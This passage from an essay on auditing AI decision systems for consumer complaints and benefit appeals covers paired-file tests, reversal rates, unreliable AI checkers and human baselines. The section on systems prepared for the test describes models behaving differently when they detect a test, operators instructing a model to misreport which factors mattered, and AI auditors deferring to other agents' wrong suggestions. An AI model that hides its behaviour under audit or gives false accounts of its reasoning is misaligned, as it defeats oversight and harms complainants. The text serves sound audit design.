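*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two language models, told to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that varied how old, educated, rich and urban the writer sounded. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. On the 1,000 complaints that Priest set aside for the main test, older, college-educated and richer styles did slightly better on average, but no gap in the share of complaints awarded money exceeded half a percentage point.

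When Priest compared two styles of the same complaint, the systems changed their decision about whether to award money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of these changes favoured no particular group, so they cancelled out in the averages. An average tone effect near zero can hide changed decisions in the same way, so an auditor should also report how often a change of wording altered the decision in either direction. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style narrowed some of the group gaps for GPT-4o mini, but it did not clearly make individual decisions more stable.

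Priest also changed the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented error by the bank that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit than after the second. This gap doesn't establish uptake, because the first edit states the bank's error as a fact in the complaint, and a model that believed everything customers wrote would do just as well. The test had no placebo argument and no bank record that contradicted the customer, so it can't distinguish careful weighing from credulity.

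Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the law a model cites affects its verdict. They told seven models to name the legal authority behind each decision, and the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. The researchers then kept the facts and swapped the authority for an unrelated one, for example by asking whether a prisoner's treatment broke the rule against torture instead of the right to private life. This changed the verdict 30.0% to 76.7% of the time on European human rights cases and a task based on US Supreme Court opinions.

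Those figures are hard to interpret because the same verdict can be right under both authorities. When Sadhu and colleagues looked only at contract questions where the right answers differed, models changed their verdict 50.0% to 66.7% of the time, though this rests on 12 cases per model. In a separate check on human rights cases, rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. A paired-file audit therefore needs known outcomes, to show how many verdicts should have changed, and a placebo, to show how many would have changed anyway.

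### Disputed answers and unreliable judges

Many complaints have no agreed correct outcome. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that AI models and 123 retired judges gave in two invented cases, using the judges' average as the benchmark. That is a reasonable way to compare sentences, but the judges disagreed with each other, so their average isn't a correct answer.

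The paired-file method avoids much of this difficulty by using only arguments that settle the matter, such as a payment date under a rule about payment dates. Yao and colleagues show one way to check such cases. Three people independently judged 40 of their requests from the written policy, without knowing the experimental conditions, and then agreed on an answer. An auditor could do the same and drop any file on which the judges could not agree.

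The audit covers the clearest cases best. It can't determine how much repayment relief the woman should get because she might lose her flat, but it can test the direction of the effect. Proof that she would lose her flat should never lead to harsher terms than the same file without that proof.

Auditors will also want AI to write and check the versions, since 200 files in four versions make 800 documents. A checker that catches obvious planted changes may still be unreliable with subtle ones. Priest had two models look for changed facts in rewritten complaints, and both caught at least 98% of the changes he had made on purpose. On ordinary rewrites, one reported a material change in 3.3% and the other in 11.7%, and their agreement on which ones was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.16).

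AI checkers can also defer to the work they are supposed to check. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a GPT-4.1 Mini auditor was right only 4.1% of the time when other AI agents had given it a wrong suggestion. Deleting one clause that tied it to the agents' suggestions raised this to 45.2%, but reduced its accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agents had been right. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off. AI judges missed faults when the record they relied on had gaps. Warning some of them about the gaps led them to catch those faults again, but also to raise false alarms again.

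The auditor can calculate the reversal rates without an AI judge, because each run ends with the debt at either $310 or $1,840. Checking the versions and reading the summaries and replies takes judgement, so people should do a good share of that work.

### Systems prepared for the test

If an agency knows that the audit will use payslips and payment dates, it may improve its handling of those and nothing else. This is harder to do if the audit uses files from recent cases, with kinds of argument the agency can't predict. To train a system to pass an audit on varied, unfamiliar files, an operator will have to make it respond to decisive arguments, which is what complainants need. If the audit only counted the points a letter mentions, training the system to pass would just produce longer letters.

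The auditor shouldn't ask the system which arguments affected its decision, because an operator can directly shape the answer. In one condition of *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the researchers tell a model to report that every factor was highly important, even if it wasn't.

A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests, using software its engineers had written for the purpose. A language model might do it without anyone intending it if the test files have odd names, missing attachments or unusually tidy arguments. Lightly altered real files are much harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

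The auditor could hide the test files among live cases, but then a mistake might create a real debt or send a real letter. A separate copy of the system is safer, though it may lack the live system's records, queues or hurried officials. A sensible compromise is to run the full test on the copy and then have people read a random sample of live cases in full. If the copy takes up most decisive arguments and the live system misses many, either the copy doesn't match the live system closely enough or the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

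Outsiders can do much less. A journalist could buy two kettles and send the shop two versions of a complaint, but submitting a false benefits claim with an invented payslip could be a crime. Even an honest complainant can't run a clean comparison, because the agency will still have the first version of the case when it sees the second. In practice, a full audit needs the agency's consent, an ombudsman or regulator with the power to demand access, or a court order. The agency could also include a right to run such tests in its contract when it buys the software, which is when that right would cost least.

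### What officials would have done

Even an uptake effect of 76 points may be worse than what the agency's officials achieved before the agency bought the system. To get a human baseline, the auditor would give officials the same files, under their normal time limits, and calculate the same two effects. Each official could see only one version of any file, because people remember cases, so this part of the audit would need many officials.

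Human judges can do poorly on tests of uptake. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, and varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they upheld the lower court's judgment at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Posner and Saran later adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) tested judges on a car-accident case. They found no detectable effect of sympathy on the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law influenced them.

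The baseline also depends on who takes part. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 law students and concluded that students cannot stand in for judges in studies of legal reasoning. An agency should therefore test the officials who decide its appeals. It should also test more than one office. According to *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), parents' success rates in appeals over secondary school places ranged from zero in some English local authorities to 95.1% in Sunderland, where 39 of 41 appeals succeeded. Those panels heard different cases, so the figures can't show how much the panels themselves differed. Giving matched files to several offices would show how much their decisions differ on similar cases.

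*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes an experiment in which a computer logged how 299 judges from seven countries used the documents. An agency could likewise log whether each official opened the payslip during the baseline. An official who neither opened it nor had a summary of it cannot have weighed it.

If officials had an uptake effect of 5 points, replacing them with System B would be a slight improvement. That would matter to the agency's decision about the software, but it would not excuse errors such as ignoring a woman's payslip and asking her for $1,530 too much.

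### What one complainant can check

The woman can run only a small part of this test on her own letter. A new debt of exactly $310 would be good evidence that the agency had used the payslip. A reduction by a round sum would be much weaker evidence, since the agency might have offered it to anyone who complained.

If the agency refuses, she can check whether the reply contains any finding that wasn't in her own letter. If it doesn't, she can ask one narrow question, such as which date the agency used for the March wages and where it got that date. If the agency repeats its sympathy and gives no date, that is a bad sign, though it may only mean that the person replying can't see the file. In many countries she can also ask for a copy of the agency's records about her. If these include a summary that never mentions the payslip, she has good grounds for saying that whoever decided the case from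 that summary did not know about the payslip.

She can also test a stated reason by removing it. If the agency says the payslip is unreadable, she can send a clear copy. If the agency then refuses her again for an entirely new reason, she should suspect that the first reason did not decide her case. She can't be sure, because her claim may have had two problems. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a similar test of AI systems that match patients to clinical trials. When the researchers changed patients' records so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, the language-model systems they compared reversed their decisions in only 48.9% to 65.0% of cases.

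She can't learn from any reply what would have happened if she had sent a useless payslip, sent none, or written more angrily. An advice charity with several hundred similar clients could get closer by comparing the results of those who sent a payslip with the results of those who didn't. But people who find and send the right document may also be better at pressing their case in other ways. Only someone who can run the same file with and without the payslip can separate the effect of the payslip from the effect of pressing the case better.
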